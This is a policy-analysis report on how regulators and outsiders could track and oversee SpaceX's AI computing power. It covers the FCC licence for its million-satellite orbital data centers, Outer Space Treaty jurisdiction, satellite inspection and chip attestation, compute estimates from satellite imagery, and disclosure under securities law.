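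The bureau still set deadlines, but much later ones. SpaceX has to operate its first Starmind satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. These dates match the ITU's timetable for large constellations, which requires the first satellite within seven years, then a tenth of the constellation two years after that, half after five and all of it after seven.

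By Riley's account, missing any deadline would void the licence, but the FCC doesn't always enforce its deadlines. Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026) reports that the agency waived Amazon's July 30, 2026 deadline for launching half of its 3,232 internet satellites, though it attached a 20-month spectrum penalty. SpaceX could reasonably expect similar treatment if it had launched 80,000 satellites by 2035.

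#### Radio as a backup

The order licenses radio equipment that SpaceX hopes never to use. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use two radio frequency bands, and only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. It must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference until it fixes the problem. The licence runs for 15 years from the time SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. In its May letter, SpaceX says that normally none of the satellites will be transmitting by radio.

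Ordinary traffic, such as a user's question, would travel by radio from an authorized ground station to a Starlink satellite, then by laser to a Starmind satellite, and the answer would come back the same way. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes this arrangement. The FCC licenses the radio links separately and could in principle order SpaceX to shut them down, but that would also cut off millions of people who get their internet through Starlink.

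The FCC's authority over a satellite comes from the radio on board. A company whose satellites communicated only by laser, with no backup radio, might not need an FCC licence and might then escape the FCC's debris rules. Few operators would go without a radio, because they could not contact a satellite whose laser failed. But as lasers improve, the FCC, which now collects the most detailed public information about satellites, may have weaker grounds to ask for it. The FAA could still ask for information before launch.

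### What the objectors added to the record

The FCC invited objections to Starmind until March 6, 2026, and received many. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) answers them, thanking NASA for its constructive input and accusing Amazon, Viasat and others of anticompetitive fearmongering.

Amazon, which runs the competing Amazon Leo satellites, called Starmind "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". It also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX found it odd that Amazon considered the plan both unlikely and a threat to competition, though an unrealistic plan could still tie up a resource that others need. SpaceX's stronger reply was that it had asked for no exclusive right to any orbit. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, wanted this written into the licence.

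Viasat, another satellite operator, objected to radio interference. Its estimate of the interference assumed that all the satellites would transmit continuously, but SpaceX replied that they would hardly transmit at all. Astronomers worried about light and heat from a million new objects. NASA asked for orbits and a deployment schedule, and feared that the lasers could disturb sensitive instruments in space.

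The Space Bureau rejected the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Riley gives two of its reasons: no FCC rule limits how many satellites a constellation can have, and the satellites' infrared brightness is outside the scope of a radio licence. The licence also partly addresses Viasat's complaint by confining the radio to backup use.

Amazon's petition may never have had a good chance. Five days after Amazon filed it, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote on X that the company should focus on its own late satellites instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands. A rival that relies on a regulator to enforce the rules has some reason to worry when the regulator's chairman publicly criticizes it while the case is open.

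The objections nevertheless led SpaceX to disclose more detail about the plan. The January application described up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. In its reply to the objectors, SpaceX published a sample arrangement of four groups, all above 680 kilometers. When the FCC asked whether this was the real plan, the May letter set out six groups, including two new ones below 600 kilometers, with the number of satellites in each. SpaceX also promised NASA detailed deployment schedules, so NASA should hold records on Starmind that SpaceX's competitors may not see.

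The objectors complained about harm to themselves. Satellite operators, for example, worry about interference, and astronomers worry about the night sky. SpaceX's reply has sections on orbits, launches, debris, radio, astronomy and the environment, but none on what the AI might do, which no company or agency in the proceeding had a professional reason to ask about.

### Is orbit beyond the law?

Computing in space is subject to law under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia, China and more than 100 other countries have joined. But Forethought suggests that AI developers could exploit uncertainty about which country's laws apply.

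Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities, so a government must keep supervising a constellation after licensing it. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. A Starmind satellite registered in the United States therefore remains under American jurisdiction while it passes over Brazil or China.

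If Congress required every developer to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, SpaceX could not avoid the duty by moving its chips 550 kilometers up, because its headquarters, staff and bank accounts are in the United States. Nor would moving the chips avoid laws that depend on where a company sells its product. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers trained them.

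However, the treaty has two weaknesses as a basis for AI oversight. It lets each country decide what supervision means, and the United States has so far supervised launches, radio and debris. It also doesn't automatically extend ordinary national laws into space. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 1990 Congress extended patent law so that an invention used on an American space object generally counts as used in the United States, but it hasn't done the same for most other subjects.

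SpaceX has used this gap in the Starmind case. Environmental groups and astronomers wanted the FCC to study the constellation's effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires such studies for major federal decisions. The act excludes decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction. SpaceX argues that satellite operations are "inarguably extraterritorial" and cites the treaty's ban on claiming territory in space.

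That argument is about territory, but Article VIII gives the United States jurisdiction over the satellite that doesn't depend on territory. SpaceX may still be right about this particular act, because whether it applies depends on where the effects are felt. Its opponents can answer that satellites burn up in an atmosphere that Americans breathe, and SpaceX has promised to study the effects of re-entry. Whoever wins, the dispute shows that people drafting AI laws should state in the text if they want a duty to cover computers in orbit.

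A developer could also register its satellites in a country with looser rules, and some operators already get their licences abroad. But the FAA licenses every launch from American soil and every launch by an American company anywhere. As long as Starship is the only rocket that can carry data centers cheaply, a developer that registers its satellites abroad would still need FAA-licensed launches.

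### When the launch company is the AI developer

A company that buys a launch has to tell the launch provider the satellite's weight, dimensions, fuel and destination, and when the satellite will arrive. Both companies keep this information on file.

SpaceX builds the Starmind satellites, launches them, carries their data and develops the AI models they may run. The FAA still gets payload information, but it comes from the company that operates the rocket, and there is no customer's file to compare it with. Outsiders lose less than they would with electricity, because they can track the satellites in orbit. They mainly lose information that they can't get by observing from the ground, such as the type and number of chips in each satellite.

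SpaceX's competitors have to give it information about themselves. Starcloud, a start-up that plans 88,000 orbital data centers, is counting on SpaceX to launch its full-size spacecraft. It has also ordered more than 50 Starlink laser terminals, enough for at least 25 satellites, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers*. SpaceX will therefore know the weight and launch dates of Starcloud's satellites, and it will carry their data. It could also delay a launch or raise the price. Anthropic depends on SpaceX in much the same way at Colossus.

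Blue Origin is less dependent on SpaceX because it has its own rocket, New Glenn. In March it applied to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites. But Forethought puts New Glenn's payload at 45 tonnes, against 150 to 200 for Starship, and notes that Blue Origin shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. Forethought judges SpaceX's closest competitors to be roughly three to five years behind. Until they catch up, SpaceX could strongly influence which other companies can compute in orbit at scale.

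The US government depends on SpaceX too. The company carried out 11 of the 12 American national-security launches in 2025, and NASA relies on its Dragon capsule to take astronauts to the International Space Station. In June 2025, after President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk announced that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, but he took it back within hours. Musk's threat was alarming because NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to carry its crews.

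The FAA still acts on safety even though the government depends on SpaceX. It halted Starship flights after explosions in January and March 2025 until it was satisfied that SpaceX could fly again safely. An official would find it harder to use launch licences to restrain SpaceX's AI business, because grounding the rockets would delay spy satellites and astronauts as well as data centers, and the agencies waiting for those launches would object.

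Payload review would be more precise, because the FAA could block Starmind satellites while allowing other payloads to launch. "National security" might cover a dangerous AI system, but that reading is untested and SpaceX would surely challenge it. Refusal also wouldn't affect satellites already in orbit. To stop those, the government would have to order SpaceX to turn them off and rely on SpaceX to obey.

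### Inspecting a data center nobody can visit

Inspectors can't enter a data center 550 kilometers up to count the racks and read the serial numbers, as they could at Colossus with a warrant. The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits between countries only to stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so even a foreign government with suspicions has no right to look inside a satellite.

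Inspecting the satellites before launch is the obvious substitute. Every satellite has to pass through a factory and a launch site, and by weight a Starship could carry about 50 at a time. An inspector could open a few from each batch, record the type and number of chips, and seal the rest until launch. Fifty satellites would hold 3,600 chips, few enough to check by sampling.

An inspection of this kind would stay valid longer than one on the ground. The owner of a building in Memphis can add a thousand chips the day after the inspector leaves. SpaceX would have no way to repair or upgrade a satellite in orbit, so the number of working chips on board could never rise, and it would fall every year as chips failed. The inspector would still not learn what the chips were being used for, because SpaceX can change a satellite's software from the ground at any time.

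Signed hardware reports could fill part of that gap. The chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory, where the owner can't read it. An inspector later sends the chip a random number. The chip combines that number with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs the result with its key and sends it back. The inspector checks the signature against the chipmaker's records. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report, and the signature makes reports very hard to forge. Recent Nvidia data center chips can already produce such reports, as part of the confidential computing that lets customers trust a rented machine.

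For the reports to be useful for oversight, SpaceX would have to register its software in advance, because a fingerprint helps only if the inspector knows which program it belongs to. Each chip would also have to keep a tamper-resistant count of its work and include it in the report, so that an inspector could learn how much the chip had computed. Because the reports would travel over SpaceX's own network, SpaceX could block them, though it couldn't easily fake them. The rules would therefore have to treat prolonged silence from a satellite as a reason to investigate.

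Astronomers may have found a third method by accident. A satellite turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat and has to radiate it away, so a busy satellite should glow more brightly in infrared than an idle one. SpaceX acknowledges that infrared telescopes can detect this heat and says it is working with the National Science Foundation to measure it. The thermal camera over Southaven worked on the same principle. The method is promising but still unproven, because sunlight also warms a satellite and nobody has shown publicly that a telescope can distinguish a rack running at half load from one at full load.

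Of the three, outsiders would learn the most about the work from signed reports, but checking them depends on who makes the chips. As long as Starmind runs on Nvidia hardware, an inspector could check each signature against records held by an outside company. If SpaceX switches to its own chips, it will install the signing keys itself, and the inspector will have to start checking at the chip factory.

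## Estimating a developer's computing power from public evidence

SpaceX doesn't publish a full list of its AI chips, and no cloud provider counts the hours they run at Colossus. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing the company has, because the chips need power and cooling on a scale that is hard to hide and another company has to make them. The estimate is an upper limit, though a rougher one than a cloud provider's count of chip-hours.

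### Evidence that a developer can't easily hide

A large AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually has to stand outside, where the rows of fans are visible in satellite images that anyone can buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, writes in its *Methodology* that it also looks for backup generators and a substation, where high-voltage power enters the site. Together, these three features distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

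A substation that looks finished may not be working yet. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that the third substation at the original Colossus looked complete in September 2025 but was not connected to the building. Images from February 2026 show the connecting cables.

Permits and utility documents provide numbers to go with the pictures. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and the generators' air permits list the capacity of each one. The total often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, used a document from Memphis's utility to show that Colossus was getting 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025 and had asked for another 150.

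SpaceX has also reported its computing capacity every quarter since it sold shares to the public in June. Its capacity was 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March, 1.4 at the end of June and, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), 1.7 by the end of September.

An outsider can compare this growth with the company's spending. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, so the 0.4 gigawatts SpaceX added in the second quarter should have cost about $15.2 billion. The AI division's capital spending that quarter was $15.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

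Such a close match is partly luck, because companies rarely pay for equipment in the same quarter they switch it on. In the third quarter SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts, which should have cost about $11 billion, but *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the whole company's capital spending at $19.6 billion. Much of the difference probably went into unfinished sites. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts the capacity under construction at 3.6 gigawatts.

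### From fans to chips

Epoch AI starts by identifying the type of cooling equipment and counting the units and their fans. It then estimates each unit's capacity from its visible features, using a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The next step is a short formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

*IT power* is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding the electricity used for cooling. Cooling capacity has to be divided by an overhead factor to estimate IT power, because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

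At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. If it doesn't know which chips are in the building, it assumes the types that the owner was buying about three months earlier. It expresses the result in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

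The cooling step is the least certain. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. The errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same comparisons. It is safer to use Epoch AI's more general estimate that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

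Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Combining sources helps outsiders estimate a site's power. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. A regulator could copy most of this approach because Epoch AI publishes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies.

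### How well it works at Colossus II

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has had 946 megawatts of IT power since June 2026, and computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put it second, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 still has the most computing power, compared with the equivalent of 818,000 H100s at New Carlisle. Amazon's chips there provide less computing power per watt, so a ranking by megawatts can be misleading about computing power.

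The 946-megawatt estimate relies on the company's own figures as well as satellite images. In its June prospectus, SpaceX listed clusters of 210 and 220 megawatts at Colossus II and said that the next phase would add over 400. These add up to 830 megawatts for the servers, and Epoch AI's standard 14% allowance for other computing equipment brings the total to 946. The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850. The images therefore match the company's account to within about 10%, which is not close enough to detect a small exaggeration.

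Satellite images can reveal a large overstatement of capacity. In January 2026, Musk said Colossus II had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's satellite image showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The prospectus later supported Epoch AI's estimate, listing the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II as about one gigawatt.

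Outside estimates can also come months before a developer's own disclosure. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus II, enough to cool about 200 megawatts or 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. More than nine months later, SpaceX described its first cluster there as about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts. SemiAnalysis may have had help from industry contacts, but counting the chillers would have been enough to get roughly the right answer.

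Even good estimates change. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus II at 1,246 megawatts, almost a third more than its current estimate. Anyone quoting these estimates should include their dates.

### A worked example

The most computing a developer could have done in a given period is:

FLOP = (power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

According to the prospectus, Colossus and Colossus II provide about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power", with more power available to run the data centers. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as server power, excluding cooling.

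*Power per chip.* In the same prospectus, 110,000 GB200 chips use 210 megawatts and 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips use 220 megawatts. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. This figure must exclude cooling because the one-gigawatt figure does. Dividing one gigawatt by 2 kilowatts gives 500,000 chips.

These chips peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

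*Utilization.* No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization for Llama 3, which it trained on 16,000 chips. A much larger cluster is harder to keep busy, so 35% is a reasonable guess for one.

*Seconds.* Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

Multiplying these inputs gives 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At that rate, the two sites would pass 10^26 FLOP, a common legal threshold, in under three days. The table shows how the estimate changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

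| Changed input | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10^27 | 2.6 |
| The gigawatt includes cooling, so each chip needs 3.2 kilowatts | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.2 |
| Only the chips in known clusters, many of them older | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 6.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 |
| Utilization of 11% | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8.4 |
| Utilization of 50% | 4.9 × 10^27 | 1.9 |

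The third row is included because the chips counted so far don't account for all of SpaceX's one gigawatt of capacity. Colossus has about 230,000 chips, most of them older H100s and H200s, and the first two clusters at Colossus II have 220,000. Together they need about 750 megawatts, which leaves a quarter of the gigawatt unexplained. Part of the next phase may already have been running, or SpaceX may define capacity more broadly than Epoch AI thinks.

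Epoch AI believes most leading developers now train with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster. Chips have a higher peak speed in 8-bit but tend to reach a smaller share of it, so the actual speedup is probably less than double.

The 11% figure comes from Glitchwire, a news site that mentions reports of xAI's utilization early in 2026. It may refer to the share of chips in use rather than how fast they run, so it is best treated as a pessimistic case.

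Combining the worst power figure with the worst utilization gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Combining 8-bit arithmetic with 50% utilization gives almost 10^28, about 14 times as much. This range is too wide to tell whether SpaceX could train a larger model than Google. But even in the worst case, the two sites would pass 10^26 FLOP within two weeks, which is enough to show that SpaceX could cross the threshold.

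### Could train, did train

So far the example assumes that SpaceX can use all 500,000 chips. Anthropic's contract covers about 325,000 of them, which would leave SpaceX about 175,000, enough for 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

Subtracting Anthropic's chips by count understates SpaceX's computing power, because many of those chips are old and slow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) subtracts H100-equivalents instead. The two sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The original Colossus, which Anthropic rents in full, had about a third of the chips but only a fifth of the computing power, so subtracting it leaves SpaceX about 1.1 million. The newsletter robonomics infers that Anthropic also has about 95,000 newer chips at Colossus II. If so, SpaceX had less than 0.9 million.

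The chip count and the contracts subtracted from it also have to be from the same date. Google's contract for 110,000 chips began in October, by which time SpaceX had more chips. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the additional 660,000 would bring the total close to 1.44 million, which implies that about 780,000 were already in place. Subtracting Anthropic's 325,000 and Google's 110,000 leaves about 345,000. A smaller contract with the start-up Reflection AI would take perhaps 18,000 more, if it pays the same price per chip as Google, leaving SpaceX roughly 330,000 for itself. That is about as many as in mid-June, when, by Epoch AI's estimates, the two sites held some 670,000 chips and Anthropic was renting 325,000.

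SpaceX also needs some of the remaining chips to answer Grok's users and to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates how many chips a developer has available, but not how heavily it uses them. Satellite images can't show whether SpaceX spent the autumn training one large model or 20 small ones. An inspector could use Epoch AI's estimate to judge whether SpaceX's account of its training is physically possible, but would need the company's logs to check whether it is true.

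The ceiling becomes less useful when a developer spreads its chips over many sites. The total will miss some sites, since small data centers are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Adding sites together can also overstate the largest possible training run, because chips hundreds of kilometers apart can't easily train one model together. For SpaceX, missing sites are the smaller problem, since analysts have found its large new sites during construction.

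The number of satellites still sets an upper limit on the computing power in orbit, but the real figure falls further below that limit each year as chips fail. An outsider estimating what SpaceX could train should leave the satellites out of the total as long as the links between them are too slow for training large models.

### Why chip makers know the most

A chip maker's sales records can fill several of these gaps, because they cover chips wherever the buyer puts them, including in small buildings and on satellites. Chips are also easy to count, and the model number gives their speed. Cooling capacity is harder to interpret because some of it may be spare.

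There are few companies to ask. Epoch AI bases its estimates of the world's AI chips mainly on the revenue of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. It calculates that Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025.

Public accounts show little about who bought the chips. Nvidia often delivers to companies that assemble servers, and its annual report identified one important user of its chips only as "one AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI is fairly sure is OpenAI. A regulator with legal powers could ask Nvidia and the server makers for the orders, which would show how many chips SpaceX had bought and when.

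A delivered chip may also sit in a warehouse. Epoch AI assumes a delay of six weeks to six months before chips start running, and estimates that only about 70% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. A chip maker can't tell which chips were running or what they were used for.

Developers that design their own chips make these records less complete, to differing degrees:

| How the developer gets its chips | Outsiders who could count them | Basis for public estimates |
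|---|---|---|
| Buys them from Nvidia, as SpaceX does | Nvidia, server makers, TSMC | Nvidia's revenue |
| Designs them with a partner, as Google does | Broadcom, TSMC | Broadcom's revenue |
| Designs them mostly itself, as Amazon does | TSMC, smaller contractors | Amazon's own statements |
| Designs and manufactures them | Possibly nobody | The developer's own statements, the size of the factory |

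The number of Google's chips is still fairly easy to estimate because Broadcom helps develop them and has to report its revenue. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies on the company's statement that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Amazon has not published official figures for the chips' power use, so Epoch AI estimated 871 watts per chip. In-house design can therefore remove two inputs from the formula as well as the sales figures. A regulator loses less information than the public because it could still ask TSMC how many chips TSMC had made for Amazon.

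If a developer made its own chips, outsiders would also lose TSMC's count. The companies that sell machines to a chip factory know roughly how much it can produce, but not how many working chips it does produce. Suppliers of memory chips might provide a better count, because every AI processor needs a known amount of memory, but this wouldn't work if the factory made the memory too.

According to capefearadvisors, SpaceX said in October that it expected Terafab, its planned chip factory, to produce chips in volume in 2028. Until then, almost every AI chip SpaceX installs will come from an outside company that knows how many it sold.

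## Using securities law to see inside an integrated company

Outsiders can estimate SpaceX's computing power fairly well, partly because SpaceX wanted to sell shares. American securities law, enforced by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a company that raises money from the public to describe its business, publish audited accounts and keep both up to date. A developer that builds its own power plants and rockets still has these duties, but integration affects how much detail it has to publish.

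### From draft prospectus to quarterly report

A company must register its shares with the SEC before offering them to the public. The registration statement contains the prospectus, which investors are supposed to read before they buy. Since 2012, companies have been able to submit a confidential draft first, so they can back out without revealing anything to competitors. SpaceX submitted its draft on March 30, 2026 and published the registration statement on May 20, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026). Its shares began trading on June 12.

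In between, SEC staff read the draft and sent comment letters with questions and requests for changes. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counts 56 comments in the first letter to SpaceX, compared with an average of 22 and a high of 45 in a recent sample of 50 share offerings. Large, complicated companies often get more, and Alibaba got 86 in 2014. SpaceX changed its prospectus in response to several comments, for example in how it described its user numbers and the expected life of its equipment.

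SEC staff can question a company's account before anyone invests, but the public learns what they asked only later. The SEC released the SpaceX letters on July 13, a month after trading began. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that one shareholder group was waiting for the letters so it could see whether the staff had asked about possible write-downs.

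A prospectus must also list *risk factors*, the main things that could go wrong. In January Musk had called AI data centers in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that they would be the cheapest option within two to three years. In the confidential draft, SpaceX warned that orbital computing relied on unproven technology and "may not achieve commercial viability" (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). Because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about, lawyers include remote dangers along with likely ones. The warning is good evidence that SpaceX knew the plan could fail, but little evidence of how likely SpaceX thought failure was.

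A listed company files an annual report with audited accounts, three shorter quarterly reports, and a notice within four business days of certain events, such as signing a major contract. The auditor checks the financial statements but doesn't normally certify other figures, such as gigawatts of computing capacity.

#### Liability for false statements

People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For statements made at other times, including posts on social media, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

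Musk has faced the second kind of case. SpaceX discloses in its prospectus that he settled with the SEC in 2018 over posts about taking Tesla private. He paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman for three years, without admitting or denying the allegations. In March 2026 a jury found that two statements he made while buying Twitter had broken the same anti-fraud law. He was contesting that verdict when SpaceX published its prospectus.

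Companies run much less risk by staying silent. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. No accounting rule requires SpaceX to publish its number of gigawatts, though it is illegal for it to publish a false one. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* reports that Musk announced his computing target for the end of 2027 on an earnings call, which companies hold voluntarily.

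Shareholder lawsuits can reveal internal documents, as the NAACP's pollution case may, but SpaceX has restricted its shareholders' right to sue. National Law Review notes that the public prospectus included more detail than the draft about these limits and about arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so even a successful claim might tell the public very little.

### Materiality

Most of these duties cover only *material* facts. Under a test the Supreme Court adopted in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Court added that the fact should significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. For events that may never happen, courts must weigh the probability against the size of the effect under a 1988 decision.

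The test works less well for safety than for investors, who mainly want to know what the shares are worth. Suppose a regulator wants to hear about every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate SpaceX's computing, such a run needs about 32 million chip-hours. At the price Google pays SpaceX per chip, that would cost about $365 million, or 2.5% of the $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue that Gerut reported. An investor could reasonably ignore it. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs far less, and its result could matter a great deal to the public without affecting the share price.

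Integration makes this problem worse because materiality depends on the size of the company. In 2025, a $200 million loss would have equaled 6% of the AI division's revenue but only 1% of the whole group's. A fact that xAI would have had to disclose as a separate listed company may not be material once xAI is part of a company that also sells rocket launches and internet access.

Safety failures do appear in a company's filings when they become expensive. SpaceX's list of legal proceedings includes several lawsuits alleging that people used Grok's image tools to make sexualized pictures of women and children without consent. Shareholders could read about the suits only after the alleged harm had happened. The materiality standard would probably not have required xAI to publish its safety tests before it released the tools.

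### Segments follow management

*Segment reporting* is the accounting rule that makes a listed company publish results for each main part of its business. Without it, SpaceX could combine rockets, Starlink and AI in a single set of totals.

The rule divides a company into segments based on how management runs it. Accountants identify the "chief operating decision maker", the person who divides the company's money among its businesses. Each business whose results that person regularly reviews is an operating segment. The company may combine segments that are similar enough, and must generally report any segment that accounts for at least a tenth of revenue, profit or assets.

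At SpaceX that person is Musk, who reviews three segments: Space, Connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI. The company renamed the AI segment "Super Intelligence" in the third quarter. Outsiders got their first official look at the segments' results in the prospectus. In 2025 the AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while Connectivity made $4.4 billion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) observed that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue than SpaceX.

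The AI segment's capital spending is the most useful figure for anyone interested in computing power. The table combines figures from the prospectus with later ones from Axios, Fortune (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| Period | AI revenue | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
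| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion |

SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as in all of 2025. Outsiders could tell from this spending, even without satellite images of Memphis, that the company was building on a very large scale.

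The segment figures don't show what the AI business owns. SpaceX says Musk does not use asset information to judge the segments, so the rule doesn't require the company to divide its assets among them.

SpaceX's accounts also don't show what one part of the company charges another. EconoTimes reports that 23 of SpaceX's 35 launches in the third quarter were for the company itself. Yet the revenues of the three segments in the 2025 accounts add up exactly to the group's total, so the accounts include no sales between segments, such as launches sold to Starlink, and no internal launch price. If SpaceX treats its AI satellites the same way, outsiders won't be able to check whether launch has become cheap enough for orbital data centers to make sense.

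A company can also redraw its segments. Until Amazon began reporting its cloud business separately in 2015, outsiders had to guess whether it made money, and it turned out to be very profitable. Musk could reorganize SpaceX so that he reviewed orbital computing together with Starlink, and investors would see one figure for both. SpaceX would have to restate earlier periods to match, but it wouldn't have to keep publishing the old split. The more completely a company merges its operations, the better its case for reporting fewer segments.

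### Dealings with insiders and affiliates

A listed company must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, large shareholder or close relative of any of them has a material interest. This rule is useful for the suppliers on SpaceX's ownership map that are only partly independent of the company.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, the company bought $506 million of Megapack batteries from Tesla in 2025, up from $191 million the year before. It also bought $131 million of Tesla's Cybertruck pickups at the manufacturer's suggested retail price. Outsiders can compare that price with the *arm's-length price*, the price two independent companies would agree on. A buyer of that many trucks would normally expect a discount.

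The dealings with Valor, an investment firm, are much larger. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and its funds held 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares before the offering. An xAI subsidiary leases computing equipment from Valor under three agreements, with lifetime payments of about $20.2 billion. Valor should therefore have its own contracts and payment records for some of SpaceX's AI hardware, and a regulator could ask for them. Given Gracias's two roles, the regulator should not expect Valor to act independently of SpaceX.

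This kind of disclosure works only while the two companies remain separate. When a parent combines its subsidiaries' accounts with its own, the dealings between them cancel out. If Tesla and SpaceX had merged, the battery purchases would have become internal transfers and dropped out of this part of the accounts.

### What SpaceX could leave out

Accounting rules require a company to report how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides 10% or more of the total, but not the customer's name. In its second-quarter report, SpaceX said that "Customer B" provided 19.5% of its revenue. The Next Web thinks this was Anthropic. The figures are consistent with that, since the share comes to about $1.5 billion and all of SpaceX's cloud agreements together brought in $1.6 billion that quarter.

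Hiding the name concealed little in this case, since SpaceX had already published the terms of Anthropic's contract. A smaller customer might not appear at all. The 10% threshold was nearly $1.5 billion in the third quarter, so at Google's price a customer could have rented about 58,000 chips without reaching it. A developer could pass 10^26 FLOP with that many chips in a little over three weeks.

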